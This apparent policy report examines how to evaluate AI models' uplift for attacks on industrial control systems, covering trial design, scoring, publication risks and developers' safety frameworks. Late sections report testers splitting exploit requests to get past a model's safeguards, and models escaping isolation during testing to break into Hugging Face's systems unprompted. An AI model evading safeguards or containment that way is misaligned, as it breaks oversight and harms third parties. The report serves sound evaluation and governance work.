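Even a well-run trial may leave the reason for its result unclear. Some readers took Hong and colleagues' finding as evidence that models can't replace hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked for other explanations in the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task had a planning stage done entirely on a computer before the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the arm with models as having chosen the right materials,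 and 12 of them went on to succeed.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate for the practical part may therefore have been as high as 41%, not 21%, and the models' wrong advice contributed to the low uplift. An industrial trial would need similar records to tell whether people failed because they misunderstood the plant or because the model misread the protocol.

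The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 result may already be out of date. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, said that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. The organiser proposes running trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that developers use in between. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its test scores, using a statistical model fitted to earlier trials. This could save a lot of money, but it needs results from many comparable trials, and few are available.

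### Adding a human expert

Uplift is easier to interpret when a trial also measures how much a human expert would help. Suppose that a third group of 40 security professionals has no model but can consult an experienced control engineer. This is again an illustration with invented numbers. If advice alone raises success from 10% to 50%, the engineer adds 40 points. The model, which raised success to 35%, closes

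(35 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 25 / 40 = 62.5%

of that gap.

The adviser arm also tests whether the professionals fail because they lack industrial knowledge. If advice had left their success rate at 10%, they would have been failing for some other reason. The 25-point gain from the model would then probably have come from another kind of help, such as faster programming.

The 62.5% is meaningful only if the model and the engineer provide the same kind of help. But the engineer might explain which alarm matters while the model fixes errors in people's code. A fourth group given both could show whether their help overlaps. If its success rate stayed near 50%, the model would mostly be duplicating the engineer's advice. If it rose to about 75%, the two contributions would add up, and the model would probably be supplying something different.

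The result also depends on the adviser. One engineer who advises all 40 people may be unusually good or bad at explaining things, so it would be better to use several. They would need clear rules about how much time they can give and what they can do, because an engineer who takes over the keyboard is no longer just advising.

With 40 people per arm, the estimate is also very imprecise. The model could plausibly have closed anywhere from about 20% to more than 100% of the gap, so this trial could not rule out that it was as useful as the engineer.

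The choice of control arm can reverse the result, even with the same numbers. If everyone in the control arm could consult an engineer, as in some of the studies that Paskov and colleagues describe, the model would appear to reduce success by 15 points instead of raising it by 25. Both figures are correct, but the gain applies to an attacker who knows no engineers, and the loss applies to a group that would have to give up its engineer to use the model.

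### Counting human help

Evaluators often help an AI agent during a test, and they need to decide which help to count. When Sperisen and colleagues ran Claude Code on RAND's challenges, a person stepped in only to deal with frozen processes, which any programmer could have done. In Forescout's experiment with a PLC, a specialist steered Claude away from dead ends, so Claude's success is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with the same model.

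A reasonable rule is to count an agent's success only if the attacker of interest could have given the agent the help it received. Suppose an agent attempts an industrial task 20 times, again with invented numbers. It succeeds 6 times without help, 4 more times after somebody restarts a frozen program, and 5 more times after a control engineer points out which reading matters. The success rate is 30% without help, 50% with restarts, and 75% with both kinds of help. For an attacker who can code but lacks industrial knowledge, the relevant figure is 50%.

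Evaluators should log each intervention when it happens. Once an engineer has given a hint, nobody can know whether the agent would have recovered without it, so the run should count as a failure for an attacker who could not have given it. Trials with people need the same care. Hong and colleagues' participants worked without guidance from staff. If staff do answer questions, both arms should get the same answers.

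Help that comes before a test is easier to overlook. A toolkit such as CritLayer, or a prompt that explains industrial abbreviations, contains somebody's specialist knowledge. An earlier run can also help by accident. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target system. Resetting the system between runs would prevent this.

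### When an agent works alone

If an agent can do the whole task, the skill of the person who starts it matters much less. Suppose an agent completes the task at the simulated waterworks 60% of the time, whoever is using it (another invented figure). The uplift is then 50 percentage points for the security professionals, who succeed 10% of the time without it, and zero for the engineers, who already succeed 60% of the time. For novices who never succeed alone, it is 60 points. The measured uplift still depends on who takes part, but only because participants' success rates without the model differ.

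RAND's follow-up suggests that some computer attacks are already close to this situation. Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. But they did not recruit new novices to run the agent, and some people might interrupt it, misunderstand its results or be unable to install it.

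To measure such effects, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people without AI, AI without people, and people with AI. Suppose the model succeeds 45% of the time alone, but professionals using it succeed only 35% of the time. Their involvement would then be lowering the success rate, and the trial's 25-point gain would underestimate the help available to an attacker who let the model work alone.

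*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* included all three conditions and added a group of experts. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) ran agents on the same challenges as 41 volunteers. All the volunteers had an AI assistant, so the study compares them with agents but can't measure uplift.

Comparisons between agents and people also depend on how they treat speed. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) scores agents with Basque and colleagues' measure, which divides points for understanding by time. An agent that earns 2 out of 8 points in one minute scores 2.0, while an expert who earns all 8 in an hour scores 0.13. The agent's score is 15 times higher, even though only the expert has understood the program.

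The number of attempts also matters. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 94% of the time. The 94% figure is relevant if failure has no consequences, as in a simulation. At a real plant, a failed attempt could alert the operators or destroy the device.

An attacker may also have to supply information the agent can't find itself, such as the waterworks' register list or a plan of the plant. If evaluators provide this information at the start, the agent's success rate applies only to attackers who already have it.

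## Which tasks and scores measure specialist knowledge?

A trial with suitable participants and a fair control arm can still fail to measure specialist knowledge. If a good programmer can finish the task without knowing anything about waterworks, a model may raise the success rate just by supplying code.

### Tasks that coding skill alone cannot solve

Evaluators can test industrial knowledge separately from programming skill by giving participants everything a programmer could produce. For a simulated waterworks, they could provide decoded readings and working software for reading the registers, then ask how the north tank will respond when the operators raise its set point from 2.35 to 2.50 metres.

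What this question measures depends on what else the participants are told. Suppose they learn that the tank has a floor area of 50 square metres, that the pump adds 60 cubic metres of water an hour, and that the town uses 45. The depth then rises by

(60 − 45) / 50 = 0.3 metres an hour,

so the tank reaches its new set point in half an hour. This is only arithmetic. A better version would leave out the town's consumption and mention that the change happens at half past six in the morning. Someone who knows waterworks would expect demand to climb as people get up, and might predict that the level will fall before it rises.

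Evaluators can check a task by having a simple program with no understanding of the plant attempt it. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, did this with a simulated chemical plant. Language models replaced the plant's operator. They received summaries of the readings and could adjust set points within limits or switch on protective controls that engineers had prepared. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the plant within its safety limits in all 39 runs. With the basic controls alone, 15 of the 39 ended in an emergency shutdown.

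However, a fixed table of alarm-response rules also kept the plant running in those 15 cases. The two differed only when Alhazmi scored their diagnoses. Sonnet 5 identified the fault in all 15 cases and the rule table in 2. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would have credited the model with knowledge that the task did not require.

The diagnosis score is also rather generous. The model chose from a list of 12 diagnoses, could make up to 12 choices per run, and got credit if any of them was right. Someone who guessed at random 12 times would be right at least once with probability

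1 − (11/12)¹² ≈ 0.65,

or about 0.89 if the fault had two accepted answers. Scoring only the first diagnosis would be a stricter test.

### A measure for each kind of knowledge

The four kinds of missing knowledge need four scores. A test based on the waterworks could look like this:

| Knowledge | What participants receive | Task | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message layout | Recorded messages in an invented format | Mark where each field begins and ends | F1 by whole field |
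| Field meaning | The same messages with the correct boundaries | Label what each field is for | F1 for each label |
| Point map | Decoded readings, operators' screens and an equipment list | Find the register that holds the north tank's level, and so on for each sensor | Shares of registers right, wrong and unanswered |
| Process knowledge | The complete map and a description of the plant | Predict how the readings respond to a normal change | Error, compared with that of a simple forecast |

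For each task, evaluators give the model the correct answers to the earlier tasks. Otherwise a model that misplaced the field boundaries would fail every later task, and evaluators would learn nothing about its process knowledge. BinPRE's zero for labels on S7comm, in the test by Xu and colleagues, is hard to interpret for this reason. Evaluators could still run the four tasks as one chain, with the model working from its own earlier answers, as long as they report that result separately.

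*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of governments that test AI), also recommends separate measurement. Suppose one model scores 95%, 90%, 40% and 15% on the four tasks, and another scores 60% on each. Both average 60%. If an attack required all four and the successes were independent, the first model would succeed about 5% of the time and the second about 13%. The average would also hide that the first model decodes very well but hardly understands the plant.

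The closest published work on the point map comes from building management. *Brick-DICL* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to match the data points in two buildings to 936 standard classes, such as "discharge air temperature sensor". Its method beat eight others, but the task was easier than an outsider's in two ways. The model was given up to 15 similar points from the same building with their correct classes, which an outsider would rarely have. It also had to identify only a sensor's class, which would not distinguish between the level sensors on two identical tanks.

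Accuracy is a poor score for this kind of task because most points are not the kind an analyst wants. If 10 of a site's 1,000 registers hold tank levels, a program that never labels anything as a tank level is 99% accurate but has an F1 score of zero. On *BTS* (2024), a dataset of building sensor readings, naive methods also get very high accuracy and very poor F1 scores.

Predicting a normal change, such as how a tank fills, is a safe but indirect test of a model's process knowledge. A model that fails probably can't identify what would damage the pump either, but success doesn't show that it can. Fault diagnosis, as in Alhazmi's experiment, is a more direct test and is still a defensive task.

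### Question sets, recordings and test plants

Evaluators can present these tasks in several formats, which differ in what they can measure and what they cost.

| Format | Realism | Cost | Repeatability | Physical danger | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low | Low | High | None | General process knowledge |
| Recorded traffic | High for messages, but nothing reacts | Low once someone has the recording | High | None | Layout, meaning and part of the point map |
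| Simulator | As good as its model of the plant | Medium | High | None | Process knowledge |
| Hardware test bed | Highest | High | Low | Can damage equipment or hurt people | All four, for one plant |
| Expert grading | Depends on the task | High | Medium, because experts disagree | None | Explanations and plans |

*IndustrialKnowEval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the largest question set. It tested 18 models on 43,282 questions from seven industries, including power and chemicals. The questions cover recall, comprehension, reasoning and engineering problems. GPT-6 Sol came first with an overall score of 83%, so a current model has a lot of general industrial knowledge.

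Such a set cannot measure knowledge of the point map. Wang and colleagues removed 745 questions that people could answer only with the source document in front of them, because those questions test retrieval. That was sensible for their purpose, but questions about the point map are of the same kind.

A model's score can depend more on the form of a question than on its content. When Wang and colleagues turned a sample of the engineering problems into multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, the model Qwen-Plus got 97% right. On another sample from the same pool, where it had to write its own answers and cover every key point, it got 18%, even though it graded those answers itself. An attacker has no list of options, so a multiple-choice score is likely to overstate what a model would contribute.

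Simulators make fair comparisons easy. Alhazmi gave every model the same faults and the same random noise in the readings, which nobody can do with a real plant. But Alhazmi notes that no published study has measured how much worse this kind of control performs in a real plant than in a simulation. In some failed runs, the models consulted a forward simulation that predicted an action would be safe, but the action later contributed to a shutdown.

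Closed equipment is especially hard to simulate. In *CTI-CRS*, a master's thesis on building industrial test ranges, Bajraktari (2026) explains that office computers are easy to virtualise, while industrial devices are mostly hardware with closed documentation. Free software such as OpenPLC can stand in for an ordinary controller, but an identical copy of a safety system with a proprietary protocol requires the physical equipment. A builder who can't get that equipment has to write a substitute or leave the component out.

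A substitute for a closed fieldbus may be good enough for testing process knowledge, but it is a poor test of decoding. It contains only what its builder already knew, so it will probably lack the private commands and odd exceptions that make the real fieldbus difficult.

Physical test beds avoid this problem. *ICS-CTM2* (2022) describes them as the most faithful option but expensive and slow to develop. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (2021) adds that experiments involving a physical process can be extremely difficult to repeat exactly, and that some processes are dangerous under attack. Hybrid test beds, which combine real and simulated parts, cost less and are easier to expand. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (2019) suggests virtual machines as a cheaper replacement for workstations and servers. For a test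 of decoding, it would make sense to spend the savings on the closed controller, which nobody can imitate well.

### Partial credit and confident mistakes

Suppose the correct answer to a question is options A, B and D, and a model chooses A and B. Exact-match scoring gives the model 0. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared options by the number that appear in at least one of the two answers, gives 2/3, or 0.67. The F1 score is 0.80.

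These choices changed the conclusions of Wang and colleagues' study. On the reasoning questions, the same model answers averaged 0.51 by exact match, 0.78 by the Jaccard index and 0.85 by F1. Reasoning looked much harder than comprehension when scored by exact match, but 17 of the 18 models did better on reasoning than on comprehension when scored by F1.

Written answers are also difficult to score because a language model usually grades them. On the engineering problems, Qwen-Plus scored answers 0.14 higher on average than GPT-6 Sol did, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The two graders ranked the models in nearly the same order, so either could be used to compare models. A claim that a model has reached a fixed score is much less reliable because it depends on the grader. The International Network's guide recommends checking automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.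 For industrial answers, control engineers would have to do the human grading, and they should not know whether a person or a model wrote each answer.

Whether partial credit is appropriate depends on how someone would use the answer. Qian and colleagues accept a broader class than the correct one, such as "temperature sensor" for a discharge air temperature sensor. That is reasonable if an engineer will review the list, but it would be too generous for a test of whether a model can find one particular register, because the neighbouring register is wrong.

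A test should also distinguish a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. One simple rule awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −3 for a wrong one. A model that is right with probability p then gains from answering only if

p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means p must be above 75%. Suppose one model labels all 50 registers at the waterworks and gets 32 right and 18 wrong. Another gets 24 right and 2 wrong, and leaves 24 blank. The first has more correct answers, but it scores −22 and the second scores 18. The size of the penalty is a judgement about consequences. A wrong guess costs an attacker little if they can test it unnoticed, and a lot if it alerts the operators.

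Models don't always detect their own uncertainty, so Qian and colleagues compare the answers of several models and send disagreements to a person. This catches some errors but misses any that the models share.

### Cost, damage and alarms

A success rate doesn't show how much each success costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) sets a spending limit for every attempt without telling the agent what it is. Researchers can then use one set of runs to work out the success rate at any lower limit. They can also calculate the cost per success, which should include the cost of failed attempts. If ten attempts cost $20 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. More expensive models don't always perform better. In Alhazmi's plant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept within the limits in all 39 runs for about $0.07 each, while Sonnet 5 did the same for $2.32.

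Evaluators also need to record what an agent does during a run. In 60 of Alhazmi's runs, across four model configurations, the right response was to do nothing, but the models intervened in 42. Only one of these interventions led to a shutdown, so a score that counted shutdowns would miss the other 41. On a real plant, each of those might have puzzled an operator enough to start an investigation.

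Some tests already score side effects. *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, tested four models on a web application and a simulated water treatment system. It scored both their progress in finding security problems and whether they kept the systems available. In a power-grid exercise that SANS describes, teams defend physical industrial equipment, and a mistake can disrupt power generation as well as set off an alert.

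A test can measure whether an agent's actions would alert the operators only if someone is watching. Sperisen and colleagues argue that cyber evaluations should include active defenders. In an industrial test, some of those defenders should know the process, since an operator may notice a tank filling at the wrong time of day before any security software reacts.

### What does one success in ten mean?

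In a simulator that resets, repeated attempts can make up for a 10% success rate. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

A real plant does not reset. Some failures let the attacker try again, and others end the attack. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds and e the chance that it fails in a way that ends the attack, the chance of eventual success is

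s / (s + e).

The same 10% success rate then leads to very different results:

| Chance that an attempt ends the attack | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 2% | 83% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 90% (every failure) | 10% |

This assumes that the odds stay the same and the attacker has unlimited time. But it shows why a success rate is hard to apply to a real plant unless evaluators also report how the failures ended. AISI reported 3 successes in 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, but its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

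An attacker with a copy of the equipment can use both kinds of environment, failing repeatedly in private and then taking the method that worked to the real plant. The more relevant figure for them is how reliably the method works once they have found it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "reach", the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, and "reliability", how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Newer models improved on both in most of the paper's benchmarks. Reliability matters more for a plant that doesn't reset between attempts.

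Scores based on few attempts are also imprecise. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 0.3% to 45%. CritBench's three runs per task can show that a model is inconsistent, but they are too few to estimate a low success rate on any one task.

### How tools, documents and budgets change a score

Elicitation means drawing out the abilities a model already has, for example with better prompts or tools. Evaluators underestimate the model if they do too little of it, but can overestimate the model if they tune their prompts to the test. CritBench's protocol tools raised scores by up to 57 percentage points, though smaller changes can matter too.

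In Alhazmi's experiment, a plant had to deliver a product of a specified composition. Sonnet 5 took the necessary action in 6 of 9 runs when the summary of the readings listed the target and the measured value, and in all 9 when it also stated the difference between them, although this added no new information. A person who knows which quantities matter would therefore get more out of the same model than a person who doesn't, and evaluators can easily supply this specialist knowledge without noticing.

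The effect of a larger token budget is hard to predict. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports steady gains from more computation on its cyber ranges, with no sign of levelling off. But *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise, found that one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on a set of security puzzles.

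Evaluators should therefore test several budgets. McFadyen and colleagues point out that low budgets indicate what attackers with few resources could do, and high budgets what well-funded attackers could do. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, evaluators have not found the model's limit.

Feedback can make an even larger difference. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit their answers up to 999 times. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Feedback like this would invalidate a test of the point map, because a model could find the tank level among 50 registers by trying them all. Outsiders with only a recording get no such feedback, so a single answer without feedback is the more realistic condition.

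A result should state the conditions of the test, as in this invented example: "The model identified 31 of 50 registers at a simulated waterworks, with the operators' screens but not the PLC program, a budget of 10 million tokens, one submission and no feedback." It should also name the exact model version and scaffold, and state whether safeguards were on and what help people gave the model. Someone who reads only "62% on the point map" can't tell whether a real attacker could get the same result.

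### What should evaluators publish?

An industrial evaluation can be hazardous. Its tools may work on real equipment, the record of a successful run may serve as instructions, and an answer key for a test of destructive process knowledge would list ways to damage a plant.

The main argument for openness is that outsiders find mistakes, as Koltai and colleagues did with the swapped counts. Nobody can check Frenos's results this way until it names its models. Other researchers also need the tasks to test new models, and defenders can't act on a score without knowing what kind of equipment it covers.

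One argument for restricting files is that nobody can take them back once they are published, and attackers may use them or future models may train on them. The argument is stronger when the knowledge in them is scarce. In recent incidents, process knowledge and the point map were scarcer than knowledge of decoding.

Evaluators can safely publish their definitions, scoring rules, test conditions, numbers of attempts and scores, including the failures. Tasks about the layout of an invented protocol or the normal filling of a tank would help an attacker little. The main reason to withhold them is contamination, so evaluators can release them once they have new tasks to replace them. Evaluators should share point maps from real sites, decoded messages from closed products, records of successful attacks and anything that explains how to cause damage only with the manufacturers concerned. Tools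 are the hardest case. CritBench's public tools let others repeat the test, but they also give an attacker working software for a published protocol. A tool for a closed protocol would help an attacker much more.

Restricted tests can still be checked if someone independent runs them. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a programme in which one organisation supplies a dataset that nobody else can see, others submit models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the results under the organisations' names. NIST says the programme is meant for data that people do not want to distribute publicly. Its three current subjects are quantum devices, human genetics and images of public emergencies, so it is a precedent for industrial testing but does not yet offer it.

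An independent host can confirm that a score is genuine, but not that the task measures what its designers intended. To check the task, evaluators could let control engineers from outside the project inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and publish their objections. Evaluators could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the test files before the first run, so that an auditor who later saw the files could confirm that nobody had changed the questions after seeing the model's answers.

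## What can developers and governments conclude from the results?

A model's developer has to decide whether to release it, restrict it or hold it back, and governments have to decide what to require of developers. A test score doesn't determine either decision. The leading developers have published frameworks that describe the capability thresholds at which they would take stricter measures. The wording of these thresholds matters, because a model could do very well on a test about a waterworks without reaching any of them.

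### How the frameworks treat cyber risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

OpenAI first applied the higher threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities, based on internal tests and experts' assessments. By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that this means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without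 a person guiding each step.

That is a threshold for autonomous capability. It isn't specific to any sector, so it could cover industrial systems. But a trial of whether a model helps programmers understand a waterworks would have little bearing on it. The wording may also change. When OpenAI rated Astra, it still cited the version from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a new one was coming.

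Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyber offence. Anthropic covers cyber offence in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. That framework has two tiers. A model in Tier 1 gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques, but large operations still depend on people. A model in Tier 2 can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new methods of attack. The tiers cover both uplift and autonomy, but their definitions don't mention industrial systems.

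The policy's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons would be a good template for an industrial one. A model reaches that threshold by functionally replacing the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A model would reach the industrial version if it could replace the control engineer an attacker is unable to recruit. A trial in which one group works with a human adviser would measure almost exactly that.

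Reaching a threshold does not automatically stop a release. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies do not. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

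Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists cyber as a form of misuse, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and harmful manipulation. The concern is therefore what people do with a model, though a misuse threshold can still depend on how much the model does unaided. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" to the framework in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of that update, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited external accountability.

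The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, gives the most attention to infrastructure. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code singles out cyber offence as one of four risks that need particular attention, and its wider examples of risk include threats to critical sectors. If a model causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to report it, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, signatories write their own risk frameworks, so they have a lot of influence over where risk thresholds are set. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has its own risk tiers for cyber offence.

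These thresholds fit industrial attacks rather badly. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's Tier 2 both emphasise autonomy and new methods, while most recent attacks on industrial equipment used exposed controllers and ordinary functions. A model could help someone misuse an exposed PLC long before it could break into well-protected systems by itself. Anthropic's Tier 1 includes this kind of help, but Anthropic's leading models are already in that tier, so the next one could remain there even if it were as useful to an attacker as a control engineer would be.

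### What a system card reports

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a detailed example. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos has fewer restrictions and is for vetted users. The card mentions attacks on critical public infrastructure as a misuse that the safeguards should prevent, but all four of its cyber capability tests are about exploiting flaws in software:

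| Test | Task | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome | Complete success in 222 of 410 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | Find and exploit flaws in open-source projects without hints | Top score on 17 of about 830 starting points |
| Firefox 147 | Exploit known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's other defences | Complete success in 245 of 250 runs |
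| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's engine and Linux | More successes than Mythos 5 |

None of these tests involves an industrial protocol, a point map or a physical process. The public results on industrial tasks come from other organisations, such as the AI Security Institute with its Cooling Tower range.

The results can't stand in for industrial ones, because even closely related skills improve at different rates. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of its attempts, slightly less often than its two predecessors, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. But it got the top score for exploiting flaws 17 times, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5. Neither skill is therefore a good guide to whether a model understands industrial equipment such as a water pump.

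Anthropic tested Mythos with its safeguards off, which is the right way to measure what the model can do. It reports no cyber scores for Fable. When Fable's classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content) detect a risky request, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers intervened throughout the cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable "does not provide an uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8".

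That compares two models, not people with and without a model. It also holds only for requests that the classifiers catch. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block cyber-physical sabotage, among other things. But a question about how a chlorine pump responds to a new set point looks like ordinary engineering, and the four tests don't show whether the classifiers would catch it.

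External testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known exploits, but never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone. They reported 11 possible breaches of the safeguards. In 10 of them, they had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. An industrial attack might be even easier to divide this way, because maintenance engineers need much of the same knowledge.

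### What failed and passed tests imply

Most tests in this field are component tests, which cover one part of an attack, such as finding the fields in a message. A model's failure on a component test can rule out a risk only if the component is necessary for the attack and the evaluators tested the model at its full capability.

Decoding is often unnecessary. Suppose that an attacker has a chance d of decoding a protocol with a model's help, and a separate chance b of getting around the problem, for example by using the manufacturer's own software. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is

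1 − (1 − d)(1 − b).

Without the model, the attacker has only the chance b. The model therefore adds d × (1 − b). These invented figures are for a model that decodes the protocol half the time:

| Chance of getting around the protocol | Without the model | With the model | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 50 points |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

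The first row resembles Triton's closed safety protocol, and the last is closer to the European supermarkets' exposed refrigerator controllers. The same decoding score would be alarming in the Triton case but almost irrelevant in the supermarket case, where an attacker would still have a 90% chance of controlling the equipment even if the model failed every decoding test.

A model's failure on a test of process knowledge would usually be more informative, because an attacker can't learn from any manufacturer's software which change will wreck a compressor. But the failure would rule out only attacks that require such knowledge, and an attacker can spoil food without it.

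The other condition, testing at full strength, is hard to meet. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. The same year, it dropped a fixed rule about how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities and adopted a general aim of matching the effort it expects from adversaries. For an industrial test, that might mean supplying protocol tools like those that greatly raised scores on CritBench.

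The number of attempts also limits what a failure can show. If a model fails all 20 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 about 5% of the time. Ruling out success rates above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

Testing models with reduced safeguards can cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes cyber evaluations in which the company did this to measure its models' full abilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it. An evaluator who connects an agent to a physical PLC should therefore ensure that the laboratory has no route to equipment in industrial use.

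Passing a component test doesn't show that a model could complete an attack. If an attacker could control the equipment 95% of the time but knew what would damage it only 10% of the time, the chance of deliberately damaging it would be about 10% (assuming the two are independent). SRE-Bench shows that current models can decode an invented protocol when they have a program that uses it. This result is a good reason to test the remaining steps, but it doesn't show that the models could get such a program out of a locked controller or would know what to do with the decoded messages.

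### Are component tests enough?

Component tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, and they show which ability has improved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, advises companies to map out how an attack would proceed and find the stages where AI help would be necessary or a major advantage. A developer that tests those stages may not need to simulate the rest. According to the EU code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), implementing appropriate measures will often require at least state-of-the-art methods, unless simpler ones can conclusively rule out the risk. A well-run test of a necessary component might rule it out.

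The case for end-to-end trials is that evaluators may choose the wrong components to test. An agent can take a route that nobody thought to test, as OpenAI's models did when they reached Hugging Face. Component scores may also fail to predict performance on the full task, since two models with similar scores at decoding an invented protocol performed very differently on the AI Security Institute's hardest range.

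But end-to-end trials have serious problems too. They are slow and expensive, and each represents only one plant. A failure can also be misleading. GPT-5.5 got stuck on the IT steps of Cooling Tower, so the trial didn't show how it would have handled the industrial controls. To find out, an evaluator would have to start it further along, which would turn the trial back into a component test.

The evidence a developer needs depends on the decision. If a model passes a test of an important component, that should be enough to justify additional safeguards, since the developer can relax them later if the concern proves unfounded. OpenAI acted on even less evidence when it warned about Astra before it knew whether the model met the Critical threshold. To justify releasing a model without safeguards, the developer needs evidence that the model fails at a component an attacker can't avoid, or that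 it fails repeatedly in realistic end-to-end trials. Neither kind of evidence would show a government whether AI has made attacks on waterworks more likely, because showing this also requires a control arm without AI.

### How soon does a result expire?

When a model passes a test, the result stays informative for a long time because later models seldom lose an ability altogether, but a failure can be out of date within months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of security puzzles in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model could reach the High threshold, without waiting for evidence that the model was dangerous.

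The AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of the pace. After six months, the length would have grown by a factor of

2^(6/4.7) ≈ 2.4.

Nobody has shown that industrial tasks follow the same trend. If they did, a model that failed six months ago would have been limited to tasks less than half as long as those a current model can handle.

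Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic dropped the CyberGym benchmark from its September system card because its models had come too close to the maximum score. Mythos 5.1 scored 98% on the Firefox test, which leaves almost no room to measure the next improvement. Only ten weeks after the September card, Anthropic released the next version of the model, which it describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

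Testing more often isn't always better. Anthropic once required comprehensive evaluations every three months, but extended the interval to six because three months left too little time for thorough work. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The EU code also ties reporting to events, requiring developers to submit a report on each model before release and update it as the risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

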